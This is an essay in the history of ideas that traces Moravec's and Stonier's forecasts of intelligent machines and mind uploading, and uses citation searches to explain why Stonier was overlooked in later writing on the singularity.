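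Moravec expected robotics to make the fastest progress on the hardest problems. He thought engineers would give machines the abilities of animals in roughly the order they evolved, starting with seeing and moving. He expected general-purpose robots to be possible by about 2000, and thought that by about 2020 they would be able to try out actions in a simulated world before taking them. He thought artificial neural networks were best suited to simple learning of the kind that slugs do, but they became the basis of today's most capable AI. He did anticipate how people would use such learning. In his 1998 preview, he imagined large computers at the factory processing training data and distilling the results into programs, which the makers would copy into many smaller machines.

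### Machines as descendants

Moravec thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children. For billions of years, genes had carried what living things learned, but people also passed on knowledge through language and culture, which was much faster. Machines would inherit the culture without the genes. "Our intellectual, but not genetic, progeny will inherit the universe," he wrote in 1978. He added that people should be glad to see their culture made robust, because they live on only through it and their children.

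He also thought that nobody could opt out. Machines as clever as people would cost less to make and maintain, so a country that rejected them would fall behind its competitors. If all of humanity rejected them, it would sooner or later meet a virus or an asteroid it couldn't deal with. Rob Kling, who organised a 1999 symposium on the subject, doubted the economics. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, he argued that industry wanted machines for specific, limited jobs and had little use for a general superintelligence. That was a fair description of the market in 1999, but companies have since sold general-purpose AI to many customers.

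The bigger difficulty is with the word "children". Moravec wrote that a machine civilisation "will certainly take along everything we consider important", including the information in human minds and genes. He gave no good reason for this certainty, and his own argument about competition counts against it. If competition favours whatever expands fastest, machines that use resources to preserve human culture should lose to machines that don't.

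He also went further than Stonier, who had left open where machines designing machines would lead. Moravec expected large numbers of cheap machines to work as programmers and engineers on their own hardware and software, which would speed up progress. This idea, which he wrote down six years before Stonier's article, is close to Good's intelligence explosion.

### Moving a mind into a machine

Moravec proposed that people who didn't want their creations to leave them behind could move their minds into machines. *After Life* describes one version, in which a robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that simulates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation and check that nothing feels different. The surgeon then removes that layer and goes on to the next, until the skull is empty and the whole mind is running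 on a computer. Afterwards, the patient could think a thousand times faster, keep backup copies, and exchange memories with others.

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) replied to the objection that the computer contains only a copy and the patient has died. He argued that a person is a pattern and a process, and that the material carrying them doesn't matter. He compared a person to a message. A sentence printed in a thousand books is still one sentence, and destroying one of the books doesn't destroy it. He accepted that two running copies of a person would diverge and in time become two people, so killing one after a year would be murder.

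This makes the question clearer, but I doubt it would reassure the patient. Suppose the surgeon makes the copy all at once and leaves the original awake. A minute later the two have hardly diverged, so Moravec would say that very little is lost if the original is killed, though the original would surely disagree. Moravec called such fear a hangover from a past in which everybody had only one copy, but that assumes his view of what a person is, which is the point in dispute.

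The gradual operation is more persuasive because it avoids having two complete candidates at once. But Penrose worried that as the surgeon removes more of the brain, the patient might gradually lose both awareness and the ability to notice its loss. The button wouldn't reveal this, since a simulation that produced the right signals would pass the test whether or not it was conscious.

### What Stonier took from Moravec, and what he added

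Stonier and Moravec both saw intelligent machines as the next step in evolution, and both wrote about self-reproducing robots, pain in machines and a merger with people. Stonier probably borrowed some of this from Moravec. The index of *Beyond Information* lists Moravec on five pages, three of them in Stonier's section on pain, and lists *Mind Children* on one of the five.

In *After Life*, Moravec describes a robot whose parts send out "success" and "trouble" messages. The robot learns to repeat whatever came before a success message and avoid whatever came before a trouble message. If the warnings spread too easily, it could develop something like a phobia. Moravec also suggests that a robot able to model other minds could generate a trouble message whenever it detected distress in one of them, which would train it to be kind. This would link its learning to other people's welfare, which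 a simple sense of pain does not do. However, the robot could also avoid the message by not looking for distress.

Elsewhere, Stonier's use of Moravec's work is harder to establish. Moravec's 1986 paper describes a portable computer that watches its owner for years, learns to imitate them and takes over their life when they die. Stonier's "alter ego computers" sound very similar, but the index doesn't list Moravec for those pages. It doesn't list him for the pages on robot factories either, though it does list the moon, space exploration and von Neumann. Moravec had proposed robot factories on the moon or in the asteroids in 1978, so Stonier may have used his idea without saying so, or both may have drawn on older ideas.

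The index has no entry for Good or for his terms "ultraintelligent machine" and "intelligence explosion". This doesn't prove that Stonier hadn't read Good, because authors don't mention everything they read and indexers leave things out. Stonier could also have met Good's argument second-hand. The index shows only that Moravec, unlike Good, was a visible source for the book.

Stonier's main addition was a broader biology of intelligence. Moravec also compared machines with animals, but he ranked them by computing power and put the laboratory computers of the late 1980s roughly level with insects. Penrose thought this kind of equivalence misleading, because a general-purpose computer that could do everything a spider does could also do much that a spider can't. Stonier looked at behaviour instead, so he could include plants, which have no neurons to count, as well as whole colonies and societies.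 He also gave more attention to the emotional machinery a robot might need.

Stonier had no calculation that yields a date. He knew how fast computers were improving, and the index has an entry for Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. But the entry refers to his history of computer hardware, more than forty pages before he explains why computers will become smarter than people. Without a unit for intelligence, he couldn't plot a machine's progress as Moravec plotted instructions per second.

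## Who cited Stonier afterwards

A search of eight later works on superhuman machines finds no mention of Stonier. Unlike Moravec, he gave no numbers for later writers to use. Vinge cited Moravec's *Mind Children* for the trend in hardware, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a forecast similar to Moravec's in 1999.

The test is crude, because a writer can borrow an idea without naming its author, but it shows whether readers of these works could have followed a reference back to Stonier. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) listed 30 sources. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) recommended hundreds of books and articles, but Stonier's name is missing from its place in the list between Gregory Stock and David Stork. The philosopher David Chalmers brought the subject to academic philosophers in *The Singularity* (2010). *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks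 from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, set out the views of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

The other four works deal at least partly with the history of the idea. They are *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* (Steinhart, 2008), *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

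| Work | Part searched for "Stonier" | Forerunners named there |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | All | von Neumann, Good, Moravec |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Reading list only | Moravec, Vinge |
| Steinhart, 2008 | All | Teilhard, Barrow, Tipler, Moravec, Kurzweil |
| Chalmers, 2010 | First 15%, without the references | Good, Solomonoff, Vinge, Kurzweil |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | All | Good, Vinge, Kurzweil |
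| Fisher and Severini, 2025 | First 30%, without the references | Adams, von Neumann, Teilhard, Vinge |
| *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025 | Passage on the singularity | Good |
| *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026 | Passage on the origin of the extinction warning | Vinge |

Only three of the eight checks are complete. The search also left out two obvious candidates, Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 survey of the intelligence explosion and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's book is the more serious omission, since Fisher and Severini credit it with a huge influence on elite opinion about the risks of AI. A citation of Stonier there would change this section's conclusion.

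Stonier's absence from Vinge's essay means less than it seems to. *Beyond Information* came out only nine months before Vinge presented the essay, and nine of Vinge's 30 sources are works of fiction. Vinge cited three science-fiction stories, one of them his own, and a magazine piece he also wrote to show how the idea spread from the 1960s to the 1980s. Stonier's 1984 article would have fitted there, but Vinge wasn't attempting a thorough survey.

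### Two searches for neglected forerunners

Steinhart's essay is a better test, because he was looking for people others had overlooked. He argued that many transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities, were working with Teilhard's ideas without knowing where they came from. He complained that Bostrom's detailed history of the movement mentioned Teilhard only once, in passing. He named the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, then Moravec and Kurzweil, as people who had developed or used Teilhard's ideas.

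Steinhart doesn't mention Stonier in his text, notes or references, though Stonier would have suited his purpose very well. Steinhart restated Teilhard's theory in terms of computing, going from molecules and cells that process information, through brains and technology, to a computer that covers the planet. Stonier's book follows much the same path, from proto-intelligence to the global brain, and ends with a tribute to Teilhard.

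One reason may be that Steinhart was writing for transhumanists and mostly used authors they already read. In that case, Stonier's absence shows that he wasn't part of their usual reading, but it is little evidence of whether Steinhart would have found him useful.

Fisher and Severini also looked for forgotten forerunners. They found the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on the growth of coal extraction, and later predicted that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In a footnote, they add Teilhard as another figure most accounts overlook. They don't mention Stonier in their account of how the movement began, though their references might include him.

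Yudkowsky and colleagues later used Stonier's favourite comparison without citing him. They ended their paper by suggesting that people "probably are to intelligence what the first replicator was to biology", whereas Stonier had compared machines to the replicator. Nothing suggests that they took the comparison from him, and anyone who thinks about intelligence and evolution together could arrive at it.

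### Ten citations

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, records ten works that cite Stonier's 1988 article in *AI & Society*. That is a small number for 38 years, but Crossref misses many citations. It counts a citation only if the citing work's publisher has deposited the reference list and Crossref can match the entry to the cited work's DOI, a permanent identifier. Publishers often haven't deposited the references in older books, and many essays on the web have no DOI.

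Crossref may be missing early citations of *Beyond Information*. The book's DOI contains the ISBN of the ebook, which Stonier's publisher did not release until December 2012, so for the first twenty years people citing the paperback probably had no DOI to give. Crossref can sometimes match a reference by its title and author, but an old citation in a printed book may never be registered with Crossref.

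The same problem would make a comparison with Vinge unfair to Vinge. The reference list of Yudkowsky and colleagues gives a DOI for Good's 1965 paper, but only the address of a NASA report for Vinge's essay. Crossref can therefore collect citations to Good much more easily, and a low figure for Vinge would mostly reflect how he published. Good's figure would be a fairer comparison, although his paper came out 23 years before Stonier's. Without that figure, the ten citations show that few scholars used Stonier's article, but not how far he was behind Good.

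*The singularity*, by Chalmers, has 427 citations in SciVal, a commercial citation service. The two services cover different publications, so the ratio of their figures would be meaningless. Chalmers was also already a leading philosopher, and he wrote when far more people were interested in the subject.

### Where Stonier was read

Stonier had readers, but mostly in other fields. They included members of the Foundations of Information Science mailing list, reviewers of his 1997 book, philosophers of information, and writers on the global brain.

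The first three groups were probably more interested in Stonier's theory of information than in his forecast. He held that information is physically real, so a crystal's structure contains information even if nobody ever looks at it. The natural objection is that the crystal has only a structure, and that information appears when somebody describes the structure or uses it to learn something. This dispute matters for defining information, but the forecast doesn't depend on it, because a computer could become better than people at physics or chess whichever side is right. Readers could therefore study his theory closely, and accept or reject it, without ever having a reason to discuss his forecast.

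Stonier's writing about the global brain was closer to the forecast, but other writers represented that idea in the discussion of the singularity. Kurzweil's reading list includes Peter Russell's *The Global Brain* and Gregory Stock's *Metaman*, a 1993 book about people and machines merging into a "global superorganism". When Hanson invited people to discuss Vinge's essay in 1998, his list included Stock and Francis Heylighen, who also wrote about the global brain.

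### How Good's passage spread

Good's paper, too, was "largely unappreciated at the time", according to Chalmers, although Good was an eminent academic. It appeared in a volume of *Advances in Computers*, which few people outside the field would have read.

Vinge quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion in full. Vinge's essay was on NASA's server, and *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version. A notice at the top of the essay allowed anyone to copy, translate or distribute the whole text. It is also on Moravec's website.

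Later writers often quoted shorter versions of the same passage. Chalmers ended his quotation just before Good's condition that the machine be docile. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* quoted only the sentence about machines designing better machines. Good's argument is still clear in these versions, but their readers wouldn't know that he had attached a condition.

These writers may have found Good through Vinge, but none of them says so, and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* gives a page number in Good's 1965 paper that Vinge's essay doesn't supply. The passage is on the third of the paper's 58 pages, so anyone who looked up the paper would soon have come across it.

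There is better evidence that Vinge's sources reached Kurzweil. At least seven of the 30 are in Kurzweil's reading list. Most were well-known books, such as *Mind Children*, but one was a 1992 company workshop that Vinge knew about from a personal communication. Kurzweil gave its exact dates, so he may have heard of it separately. Still, two people are unlikely to have chosen it independently, and the simplest explanation is that Kurzweil used Vinge's list. If so, a mention in Vinge's essay could have brought Stonier to the attention of Kurzweil, who later did the most to popularise the singularity.

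Good's later work shows how much being cited depended on the passage. In 1970 he wrote a second paper on superhuman machines and proposed an association to discuss their implications. The paper was briefly famous for revealing details of his secret wartime work with Turing. But despite his reputation and earlier paper, apparently no article cited it for its discussion of machine superintelligence until Muehlhauser and Salamon did in 2012.

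### Why Stonier was left out

Stonier's publisher probably made him harder to find. The singularity discussion took place largely outside universities, in the internet forums, popular books and workshops that Chalmers describes. People there could share Vinge's essay for free, but they had to buy or borrow Stonier's book, which had no electronic edition for twenty years. Good's case shows that work from an academic publisher can still become known if somebody later quotes it where more people will see it. None of the works searched did this for Stonier.

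Stonier's 1984 article was also forgotten, even though it appeared in a popular computing magazine, so his publisher can't be the whole explanation. Vinge had published a one-page opinion piece in another magazine, *Omni*, a year earlier. Like Stonier, he predicted that people would create intelligences greater than their own but didn't explain how. According to Fisher and Severini, he wrote that the process could not yet be predicted, and that this was "not important".

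Vinge had a memorable word for the moment when machines would overtake people. He called it a singularity and compared it with the centre of a black hole, beyond which nobody could see. More than forty years later, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* quotes his piece together with two statements from 2025. Elon Musk said that people were on the "event horizon of the singularity", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that they were past it. Stonier coined *Homo sapiens cerebrus* for children who grew up with computers, but he had no comparable name for machines overtaking people.

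Vinge also had advantages besides the word "singularity". His fiction already had an audience, and he returned to the idea ten years later in an essay that cited his earlier magazine piece. The comparison supports the explanation that Stonier lacked a slogan, but it can't separate the slogan's effect from the audience's.

Stonier's failure to give a date probably mattered less, though it did keep him out of some discussions. Chalmers listed the years by which Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky expected superhuman or human-level machines, and Stonier's open-ended range would have looked odd beside them. But Chalmers preferred to say "within centuries", which he considered conservative. Most histories leave out Adams even though he named a year, and Teilhard found followers without offering a timetable.

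His vocabulary is an even weaker explanation. Stonier wrote about evolution, information and the history of the universe, which may have put off some engineers, but Kurzweil wrote about the same things and became famous. By Fisher and Severini's account, Kurzweil traced a growth of order from the first chemical structures through life, brains and technology to a singularity in the mid-2040s, after which intelligence would spread through the universe. He also plotted this progress as an accelerating curve, which readers could argue about even if they disliked the cosmology. Readers who saw only a publisher's summary of Stonier's work or skimmed his chapter headings would have found the cosmology but no such curve.

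Stonier died in 1999 and could not promote his work when interest grew. He missed Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller and the Singularity Summits, conferences that brought the subject a wider audience. An invitation to the 2009 summit led Chalmers to write his paper. But Stonier was alive when Vinge wrote his essay, when Hanson chose his commentators and when Kurzweil finished his reading list, and all three left him out. Teilhard, moreover, gained readers among transhumanists long after his death in 1955.

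The most likely explanation is that no later writer brought Stonier's ideas to a larger audience, as Vinge did for Good's argument and Barrow and Tipler did for Teilhard's ideas. Good and Teilhard had each left an idea that another writer could use outside its original context. The closest equivalent in Stonier was his remark that no steam engine had ever designed another. The remark is short and easy to understand, but he used it to raise a question, and writers who wanted a complete argument about what would happen next could find one in Good.
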